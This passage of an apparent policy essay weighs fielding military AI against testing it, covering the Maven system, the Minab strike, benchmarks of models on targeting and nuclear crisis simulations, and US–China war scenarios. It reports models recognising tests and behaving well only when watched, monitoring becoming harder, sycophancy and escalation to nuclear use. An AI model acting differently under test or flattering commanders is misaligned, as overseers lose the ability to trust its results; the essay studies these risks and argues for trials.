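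Mistakes of this kind are older than Maven. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab with American strikes on an Afghan medical facility in 2015, which killed at least 42 people, and on misidentified people in 2021, which killed ten. Judging Maven fairly would require comparing the rates of wrongful strikes before and after its introduction. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, looked at early use of the system in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm. Harm rose after Maven arrived, though the timing alone does not show that Maven caused the increase.

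### Testing a model that may recognise the test

Unlike a torpedo, a frontier AI model can sometimes distinguish a test from real use, an ability called test awareness. Small inconsistencies in the test's data or simulated tools can reveal that it is a test. The model may then give the answers its examiners hope for but act differently with real users, which makes its test results a poor guide to its behaviour in use. OpenAI has acknowledged this problem in its newer models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

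How far test results differ from a model's behavior in real work depends on how often the model also suspects a test during real work. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and misbehaves in 10% of tasks when it does not. If it suspects a test in 95% of test cases, it will misbehave in 5 of every 1,000. If it suspects a test in only 20% of real tasks, it will misbehave in 80 of every 1,000, sixteen times the rate in the tests. If it suspects a test in 95% of real tasks too, the two rates will be the same.

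Alignment tests can still catch faults that a model does not conceal. If a vendor runs them before release, the Pentagon benefits without losing time, because its 30-day target for deploying a model starts only at release. However, the vendor's standards for public use may not cover what a targeting cell needs.

Browne and Bailey propose that a military AI system should pass five checks before fielding: alignment, confidence based on evidence, governance, data and the readiness of its users. They admit that complete assurance of alignment is arguably impossible, and suggest passing a system if extensive tests show no violation of set limits. Test awareness weakens this evidence, because a model that behaved well only during tests would also have a clean record.

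The fielding rule leaves out a fault that a model conceals from every test, because waiting would not remove it. But the fault may still make the system not worth using for some jobs. Let u be the chance of a serious fault that tests would miss. The expected monthly value of using the system is then

(1 − u) · b − u · h

In an invented example, the chance of a concealed fault, u, is 10%, and a working model provides 10 units of benefit a month. If the model drafts letters, a fault might do 8 units of harm a month, so the expected value is 9 − 0.8, or 8.2. If the same model chooses targets, a fault might do 200 units of harm, so the expected value is 9 − 20, or −11. More months of the same tests would not change either result. Using the model only for letters would avoid the expected loss and keep the gain, so concealed faults are a better argument for limiting a model's use than for delaying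 it.

Delay is worthwhile if someone can use the time to invent better tests or ways to catch misbehaviour in use. One way to catch such misbehaviour is to have a second AI model review the first model's actions and written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) calls this kind of oversight critical because "alignment is not solved", but reports that pre-release tests suggest several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

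### How models perform on military problems

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with names and places disguised. The models had to recommend a course of action. Military law experts wrote the scoring checklists, and three language models applied them. Decision quality, scored from 0 to 1, covers matters such as target choice and timing. Legal compliance is the share of legal constraints that a model's recommendations met.

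| Model | Decision quality, open country | Decision quality, cities | Legal compliance | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.91 | 0.74 | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.88 | 0.71 | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.39 | 0.16 | 35.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.33 | 0.11 | 31.0% | 1.5% |

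Even the best model broke about one legal constraint in 12. Disproportionate force made up 38% of all violations, and attacks on protected sites 27%. The models usually went wrong because they failed to identify a constraint that applied, and seldom identified one but broke it anyway. All nine models did best in conventional wars between states and worst in cities and other difficult terrain, in irregular wars, and when one side was much stronger than the other.

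Li and colleagues ran the tests in January and February 2026, so the results cover roughly the generation of models available when the Iran campaign began. Vendors have since released stronger models, which would probably score higher. The three scoring models, GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also among those tested. None of the paper's five research questions compares the models with human officers, who also break the law of war. The scenarios contain deliberate legal dilemmas, so the 8% failure rate does not apply to the 13,000 strikes in Iran.

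The results for small models matter because a drone or a laptop with no network connection can't run a large one. To make a model fit, engineers often store its numbers less precisely, a process called quantization. When Li and colleagues compressed Llama-3.2-3B to a quarter of its original precision, its legal compliance fell from 31% to 7.5% and its decision quality from 0.17 to 0.10. Tests of an uncompressed model are therefore a poor guide to the compressed version, just as practice shots with water in the warhead were a poor guide to the Mark 14's exploder. Even after compression, the small models met a five-second time limit in less than 15% of scenarios.

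### Repair in days, if someone reports the fault

Software ought to be much easier to repair than a torpedo. In 1991, engineers corrected the Patriot's clock in five days, but delivering the corrected software to Dhahran took longer. Today a vendor can send an altered model or a new filter over a network in minutes, so once engineers know the cause of a fault, they could fix it in a few days.

Finding the cause may take far longer. The US military normally assesses the damage from a notable strike in three stages. Cohen reports that the first two were complete within a week of the Minab strike and indicated that the US was responsible. In the third, analysts review all the relevant images and other intelligence, but by early July nobody had ordered it. Central Command also restricted what investigators had learned in interviews to a handful of officers, although other commanders were still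 launching strikes and could have used the information. A US official told Cohen that a separate investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that it took time because the failures went back years. That may justify a slow verdict on who was to blame, but it doesn't justify keeping a warning about old data from the people choosing the next targets.

A Senate bill from October 2026 would help the Pentagon learn sooner of faults that vendors find. Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that companies with Pentagon AI contracts of $100 million or more would have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours. They would have to report serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour by a model within seven days of learning that the issue was material. The duties Vincent describes fall on the companies,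 so they would not have made Central Command release the interviews it withheld.

Rapid replacement creates a different problem by giving users less time to learn where a model tends to go wrong. The officers who read sensor printouts in Thailand similarly needed feedback to learn the quirks of each sensor. Suppose this learning takes 60 days of regular use. If a model stays in service for 180 days, its users have that knowledge for two-thirds of the time, but if a new model replaces it every 30 days, they never acquire it. The 30-day target does not require anyone to retire the old model, so a cautious unit could keep it while learning the new one. Some experience also carries over, especially between models from the same company.

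The Pentagon has already lost some of its wartime experience with Claude, for reasons unrelated to any fault in the model. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, which Anthropic is challenging in court. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that all of Maven's work and about 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved to other models by September 2026. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok, xAI's model, much faster. Neither remark addresses how often the new models are wrong, and what Central Command's staff learned about Claude's mistakes in those 38 days may not apply to its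 replacements.

### Which outputs people can check

Frontier AI resembles the Bombe in some jobs and the Vietnam sensor network in others.

| Output | How to check it | When the answer comes |
|---|---|---|
| Computer code | Run it on problems with known answers | Within minutes |
| Summary of a report | Read the report | Within the hour |
| Target nomination | Compare it with recent images and other intelligence | Before the strike, if somebody looks |
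| Judgement of an enemy's intentions | Wait to see what the enemy does | Weeks later, or never |

Of the AI's outputs, code is the most like a Bombe stop, a possible Enigma setting that codebreakers could quickly test. A programmer can run the code at once, and a failure wastes a few minutes but usually does no harm. Testing can still miss faults. The Patriot missile system's software worked for years before it failed after running for 100 hours on end. Michael named coding as one of Claude's strengths.

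A target nomination is harder to check. An analyst can look at a new satellite image before the strike, and at Minab, images since 2018 had shown brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. But if nobody looks, the strike itself gives misleading feedback, because operators can see through Maven's sensors that a missile hit the building they chose. The compound at Minab took three hits, which would have looked like success on a screen. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a human or a machine makes the decision.

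It may never be clear whether a model's assessment of an adversary's intentions was correct. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at the Pentagon's mapping agency, has said that language models can help analysts interpret such intentions. Suppose a model warns of an attack, the commander reinforces the border and no attack comes. The model may have been wrong, or the reinforcements may have deterred the enemy. Colonel Lownds had the same difficulty interpreting quiet nights at Khe Sanh. This uncertainty is especially concerning because some research suggests that models tend to recommend escalation when used to advise on military decisions.

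Users can also ask a model questions whose answers they can check. An analyst could ask for the date of the newest image behind each target nomination, and for any public record of a school or hospital at the same address, rather than whether the building is a legitimate target. A colleague could confirm the answers in minutes. Lewis says militaries rarely ask for features to prevent civilian harm and so do not get them. At Minab, though, alerts about old intelligence already existed, and commanders bypassed them.

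### One model everywhere

Maven has spread well beyond targeting. All the US combatant commands use it. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that it now handles logistics, supply chains, force readiness and budget data, replacing "six, eight, ten" older systems. CSIS infers from Palantir's growth figures that Maven has roughly 80,000 users.

Such wide use changes how errors combine. Suppose ten headquarters each face the same enemy decoy, and any given AI system has a 5% chance of mistaking it for a real missile launcher. If they use different systems that err independently, there is about a 40% chance that at least one headquarters will make the mistake, but only about one chance in ten trillion that all ten will. If they share one system, there is a 5% chance that all ten will make it together. The average number of mistakes is 0.5 in both cases.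 But when the shared system is wrong, no headquarters is left to notice the error, and an enemy who finds a decoy that works can use it everywhere.

The fielding rule assumes that harm adds up steadily from month to month, so it doesn't describe ten simultaneous errors well. The US submarine force had this problem with the Mark 14, since every boat carried the same torpedo with the same faults. But a single repair corrects a shared fault everywhere, and users have more chances to notice it, provided someone collects their reports.

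Michael has called the Pentagon's sole reliance on one model a mistake. He was thinking mainly of the risk that a vendor would fall behind its rivals, but using several models also helps with shared errors. In May 2026 the Pentagon reached agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some of these companies mainly supply chips or computing, so the agreements do not provide eight independent frontier models.

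Models from different companies can also fail in the same way. In the WARBENCH tests, the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all refused scenarios linked to the Arab–Israeli conflict, while no model refused any from the former Soviet Union, though those were just as violent. A commander who was refused by one American model and switched to another would probably have been refused again. Using different models also does not help when they all rely on the same outdated database.

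### Human review and over-trust

Defenders of military AI reply that all these faults are manageable if people review the output and limit the machine to narrow tasks. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a conference in May 2026 that humans and machines both make mistakes, and that a team in which each checks the other could "drastically reduce the errors". Bletchley Park is a good precedent, because clerks there rejected the Bombe's many wrong answers every day without harm.

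The clerks, however, had an independent check in the intercepted message. A second check helps only if it can fail separately from the first. Semafor points out that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site at Minab was military. A second or third reviewer with the same file would probably have approved the strike too. If the reported findings are right, staff also expected Maven to catch old data, while its maker regarded that as somebody else's job.

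The volume of work makes review harder as well. Suppose 5% of nominations are wrong and reviewers catch 90% of the errors. With 100 nominations a day, five are wrong and reviewers approve one wrongful strike every other day on average. With 1,000 a day, 50 are wrong and they approve five wrongful strikes a day. To get back to one every other day, they would have to catch 99% of the errors while working at ten times the pace.

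People don't reliably become more careful when a machine is helping them. Browne and Bailey note that operators of past military automation have both trusted it blindly and rejected its advice outright, depending on how designers presented it and what feedback it gave. The reported findings on Minab are the most direct evidence of over-trust in the Iran campaign, though they concern "some" staff, and the Pentagon has not published how many or how much difference it made. The commanders who bypassed alerts were in a hurry rather than too trusting of the machine, and a better model would not have slowed them down.

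Narrow tasks would make review easier because users could learn which mistakes to expect, but the trend is toward broader use. Maven now lets people who can't program build their own AI agents for routine work. One official told Vincent that staff must run a product through AI at least once before bringing it into the office. The official wanted them to learn a new skill, and the rule may achieve that, but it applies whether or not the model is good at the task.

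Central Command could test how well its analysts review targets without waiting for another strike like the one in Minab. In an exercise, it could add some targets with old images or a nearby school to the analysts' normal queue, without saying which they were, and count how many the analysts caught at 100 nominations a day and at 1,000.

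## What the choice would look like in a US–China war

The US Navy took 21 months to repair the Mark 14 torpedo, and the Army took 15 days to correct the Patriot's clock. In a month-long war over Taiwan, only a repair as fast as the Patriot's would arrive before the fighting ended, while in a two-year war both would. Whether to field an unproven AI system therefore depends partly on how long the war will last.

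### How long the war might last

*The Short-War Illusion* (2026), by the former CIA analyst Curlee, argues that China's easiest route to victory is to strike Taiwan's leaders and seize the island before the main American force arrives, which could take weeks or months. Curlee doubts that such a war would stay short. Russia tried to take Kyiv within days in 2022 and ended up in a war of attrition. The United States and Israel killed Iran's supreme leader at the start of their 2026 campaign, but more than 100 days passed before a ceasefire, which then collapsed. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, also expects great-power wars to be long, though it accepts that one over Taiwan could be an exception.

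*War with China over Taiwan won't end well for anyone* (Responsible Statecraft, 2023) describes a war game that CSIS ran 24 times, with results that ranged from a quick Chinese defeat to a long stalemate to a Chinese victory. In several CSIS games, American forces used up some types of long-range missile within a week, according to the center's *Is the United States Prepared for a War with China?* A new Tomahawk cruise missile takes about three years to produce, and the Iran war had already reduced stocks.

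A war can continue after missiles run out. The think tank CNAS (2023) uses "exhaustion" to mean the point at which forces can no longer mount large offensives. It describes a protracted war as one that continues after at least one cycle of exhaustion and recovery. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, seems to expect something similar. He wants to fill the Taiwan Strait with drones for a month, "which buys me the time for the rest of everything". A pause for recovery would also be a good time to repair faulty software.

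The fielding rule assumes that the war lasts long enough for the tests or the repair to finish. If the war lasts only one month, while the tests take 6 months and a repair takes 21, a force that waits for the tests never gets to use the weapon, and a faulty weapon can't be repaired in time. The gain and the harm then both last one month, so fielding is the better choice as long as q, the chance of a serious fault, is below b / (b + h). The invented weapon from section 1 provides 10 units of benefit a month when it works (b) and does 8 units of harm a month when it doesn't (h), so the limit is about 56%, compared with about 26% in a long war.

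A short war makes it easier to justify fielding an immature weapon once fighting has started, because the harm ends when the war does. But it also leaves no time to fix the weapon, so any useful testing has to happen before the war.

Vendors might correct an AI model even during a short war, but only for users they could still reach. Curlee describes a Chinese theory of "systems-destruction warfare", which aims to paralyse an enemy by cutting the links between its sensors, commanders and weapons. If such an attack worked, a headquarters in Hawaii might get a corrected model in minutes, while a unit on a cut-off island kept using the faulty one.

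### How large a lead speed would protect

The best-known estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which their makers keep on their own computers. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

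Both estimates leave out models that companies or governments have not released, which may be the ones that matter most in a war. Neither measures how well a model does military work, and both give little indication of how many copies each side could run at once. Lin Junyang, who led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. The English translator of Rong and Hu's *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025), an article in a Chinese military newspaper, reports the remark.

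In a war, the important gap is between the models that the two sides' forces are actually using. America's lead in the field equals its lead in developing models, plus China's delay in fielding a new model, minus America's own delay. Suppose the United States is three months ahead in development, and China takes four months to field a model while the United States takes one month. American forces are then six months ahead, and two more months of American tests would reduce this lead to four months. If China also needed only one month, the lead would be three months, and the same tests would reduce it to one month.

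The chance of losing the lead because of testing (p in the extended rule) therefore depends heavily on how fast China's military adopts AI. Outsiders can't measure that speed reliably, according to NBR's *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs*.

The lead is also worth less if forces already have a good model. Users can keep the previous version while testers examine the newest one, so b, the monthly gain from fielding, is only the improvement between the two. That improvement may be close to zero for a planner writing routine orders, but it could be large if the new model can find a kind of software flaw that the old one always missed.

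### How China's military is adopting AI

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), is buying AI in small, quick projects. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 public requests for AI-related goods and services from 2023 and 2024. Most had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. One asked for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others sought tools to detect American ships and submarines, or to predict political unrest from news and social media. The PLA also hopes that AI advice will make up for weaknesses it sees in its officers.

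These requests do not show whether the PLA received what it wanted. In a July 2026 notice, it asked for the Chinese model DeepSeek to support "intelligent attack" at a cyber training range, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). The US congressional committees that found the notice did not identify a live operation that used the model.

Some Chinese writers share the worries of American critics. In a *PLA Daily* article on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human abilities, Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defense University say technological gaps between countries will very probably lead armies to send immature AGI weapons into battle. They fear that accurate predictions could make leaders overconfident, and that strong offensive weapons could make striking first seem the best defence. In June 2026, the newspaper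 warned about sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear. According to *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026), the newspaper thinks a sycophantic model could confirm a commander's existing plan by ignoring the alternatives.

According to InternetUA's summary of a Bloomberg report (2026), others are keener, including Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, the head of a PLA engineering university, who wrote an article calling for AI to automate decisions in real time. By contrast, Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, counted 45 *PLA Daily* articles in 2018 asserting that the human commander has the final decision over AI, and 153 in 2025. Lim cautions that the newspaper prints what the leadership authorises, so the count can't show what officers privately believe.

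In 2023 a US Air Force research institute predicted that the PLA would not use generative AI widely in battle until it fully trusted the technology (The Washington Times, 2023). The purchases since then don't refute this, because using the technology in training doesn't show that the PLA would use it widely in battle. But a military that runs hundreds of small trials could move quickly from experiments to combat use if a war began.

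Lim points out that better models would not fix unreliable data from China's officers. Xi Jinping, China's leader, has removed five of the six officers he appointed to the top military commission in 2022. Officers who have seen their superiors removed have good reason to exaggerate their units' readiness, and any AI tool that uses their reports will learn from the exaggerations. Lim expects tools that rely on sensors, such as those for finding ships, to suffer much less. The argument is plausible, but Lim gives no example of a Chinese AI system failing this way.

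### Finding software flaws

Both sides would use AI to search for flaws in military software so they could repair their own and attack the enemy's. An engineer can check most of the results, because a model that reports a flaw can also write a short program to exploit it, and the engineer can run that program on a copy of the software within minutes. A false report wastes a little time, but a missed flaw is more serious because nobody notices it until an enemy uses it.

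On defence, the worst likely error is a repair that crashes a working system, such as the network that passes radar tracks between ships. Engineers can reduce this risk by trying the repair on a spare system first. Attacks are harder to test because nobody has an exact copy of the enemy's network. An attack on a port's computers might do nothing or might spread to a hospital's.

The fielding rule strongly favours speed for defensive work. In an invented example, a new model is worth 20 units a month if it works, but has a 40% chance of a serious fault, such as writing repairs that break other programs. Engineers catch most of the bad repairs, so a fault does only 5 units of harm a month, and the vendor can correct it in half a month. Testing for three more months would lose an expected 0.6 × 20 × 3 = 36 units of benefit, while fielding the model now would cause an expected 0.4 × 5 × 0.5 =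 1 unit of harm. Fielding it now would still be better even if the chance of a fault were 95%.

### Planning supply

A supply officer can quickly check whether a plan loads more fuel than a ship can hold, or sends the same ammunition to two places. A forecast of how much each unit will need is much harder to check. A bad forecast may show within days, when a base starts to run short, but a replacement cargo could take two weeks to cross the Pacific.

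The worst error would be sending scarce missiles to the wrong place in the first week, when American forces might be using up their whole stock. Such an error could lose a battle. Planners can limit the damage by holding some missiles back and by checking the model's estimate against a rough one of their own. Chinese planners may find this harder than American ones if Lim is right about false readiness reports, because their own estimate would rely on the same reports and be wrong too.

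### Nominating targets

In a fight over the Taiwan Strait, analysts would have little time to check a proposed target against other images or signals, because ships move and the attacker would use decoys. They might learn of a mistake within hours if a drone or satellite could see the wreck, but by then they would have lost a missile that takes years to replace.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) ran 90 simulated crises in which language models chose actions for rival states. All three models tested struck civilian objects. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. The models also accepted more civilian harm as a crisis went on. These are old models, and they acted without human review, so the rates are a poor forecast for current targeting software. But the nearly fourfold difference between the two models suggests that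 a military could reduce errors by comparing models before buying one.

For ordinary mistakes, the fielding rule may still favour speed. Suppose a new targeting model is worth 30 units a month but has a 20% chance of a serious fault that does 40 units of harm a month and takes one month to fix. Two months of testing would give up an expected 48 units of benefit (0.8 × 30 × 2) to avoid an expected 8 units of harm (0.2 × 40 × 1), so the rule favours fielding the model now.

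But a model could mistake a nuclear missile unit for a conventional one, and China might take the strike as the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies, in which military researchers feared that American AI could help to find and strike China's nuclear missiles. Even a targeting model that worked perfectly could therefore be dangerous, if it led China to launch early for fear of losing its missiles.

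Suppose the faulty model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each month of setting off a nuclear war. If such a war counts as 100,000 units of harm, the expected harm rises by 20 units to 28, and the rule still favors fielding. If it counts as a million, the expected harm is 208 units, and the rule favors waiting. If it counts as a million but the monthly chance is 1 in 10,000, the rule favors fielding again. Nobody has evidence for either the chance of war or the harm assigned to it, so the result depends on guesses.

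The rule also treats time to fix as a way of limiting harm. A quick repair would shorten the period in which the model could cause a nuclear war, but it would be worthless once the war had begun. Commanders could instead keep the model away from decisions where a single mistake might be irreversible. For example, they could keep most of the 48 units by using it against ships in the strait but not against missile forces on the mainland.

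### Advising leaders in a crisis

An AI model could summarise intelligence for a president, predict how Beijing would respond or recommend a course of action. Staff could check the facts it cited but not the recommendation, because they would see only the result of the option the leader chose. The worst error would lead to nuclear war, and it might become apparent only after the missiles had been launched.

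Researchers have therefore studied how models behave in simulated crises. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early experiment in which models ran rival states for a simulated 14 days, choosing from 27 preset actions. None of the models de-escalated over the course of a simulation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario strongly affected their answers.

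Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. Neither saw the other's choice until both had moved. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

| Model | Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use | Games in which it reached a strategic nuclear threat | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
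|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 escalated to tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne notes that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. If deadlines were the cause, the result is worrying for a Taiwan crisis, in which American leaders might have only days to act before China controlled the island.

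*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used single questions instead of games. It covered 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked eight models each version five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers. The combined share of threats and use averaged 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States.

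The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to an escalation question agreed only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. A president's adviser who asked only once might never learn that asking again would have produced the opposite advice. Asking several times is easy and would reveal the inconsistency, but a model can also be consistently wrong.

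### Whether the simulations exaggerate

One flaw in Payne's results is that the game's random accidents could replace a model's choice with a more aggressive one, but never with a milder one. According to *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, each action at the nuclear level had a 5–15% chance of causing such an accident, and there were 46 in the 21 games. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars happened because accidents replaced GPT-5.2's choices. Gemini chose the third deliberately.

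The two larger studies also got very different results for the same model. GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in 64% of Payne's games but chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. Part of the difference arises because the first figure counts games and the second counts answers. A model that used nuclear weapons on 2% of turns would do so at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games, roughly the average length. The rest may come from the accidents, the deadlines or the way one threat led to another over many turns.

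A broader objection is that games between models can't predict how humans will fight. Panda and Reddie suggest in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026) that models escalate partly because they have learned from books about threats and resolve, and from governments that exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Far less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a war. The objection is right about predicting wars, but if a leader consults a model, its tendency to escalate matters, whatever the cause.

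The studies still leave out the leader, who can reject the advice. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models', and their multiple-choice format excluded conditional offers and requests for more information. When they added a "none of the above" option to a sample of questions, the models used it in 19% of escalation answers, often to combine diplomacy with pressure. The results are a good reason for caution about AI advice, but they don't show how often it would change a real decision.

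### How the three views apply

Supporters of early fielding can argue that in a month-long war, forces would fight with what they had on the first day. A model still in testing would be useless to them, and staff who had never used one could not learn it in time. This is a strong argument for issuing models in peacetime, especially for finding software flaws, because each month of delay leaves weaknesses that China might find first. It also applies to supply planning, if officers keep their own estimates.

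Those who want proof before fielding can accept this and ask for the tests to start now. A few months of testing before a war would lose no battles unless the war began during them, and users can keep the previous model in the meantime. The case for testing first is strongest for strikes near nuclear forces and for crisis advice, where a later repair might not help. It is weaker if its supporters can't name a test that would find the fault they fear.

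The third view is that people and procedures will matter more than a few months' lead in models. CSIS quotes Andrew Marshall, who long led the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment: "The most important competition is not the technological competition." Lim's account of the purges supports this view, since a Chinese commander with an excellent model and false reports may do worse than an American with an older model and honest reports. But the United States can't assume it has the better organisation. At Minab, its officers relied on old data and bypassed the alerts meant to catch it. And if a new Chinese model could break into networks that American engineers thought were safe, good procedures would only partly make up for having a weaker model.

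### What peacetime trials could settle

Trials before a war could replace some of these guesses with measurements.

- **Software flaws:** Engineers could plant known flaws in a copy of a military program and count how many a model finds, how many it misses and how often its repairs break something else.
- **Supply:** Planners could run a model alongside their usual methods in a large exercise, then compare both forecasts with the fuel and spare parts that units actually used. They could repeat it with some of the reports missing or false.
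- **Targets:** A fleet exercise could mix warships, civilian vessels and decoys whose positions the organisers knew, and measure the errors of analysts with and without the model as the pace increased.
- **Repairs:** The organisers could insert a harmless fault, cut some of the network links and time how long a correction took to reach every unit. That would give a real value for L, the time to fix.

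None of this would reveal how China would try to deceive the models once it had seen them at work. A trial at sea also can't reproduce the fear and confusion of a missile attack.

Crisis advice is the hardest to test, but experienced officials could play the same Taiwan crisis in two sets of teams, one with a model and one without. With enough teams, the organisers could measure whether the model made players quicker to threaten to use nuclear weapons, and whether players noticed when its advice changed from one attempt to the next. The organisers still would not know whether a real Chinese leader would have backed down.
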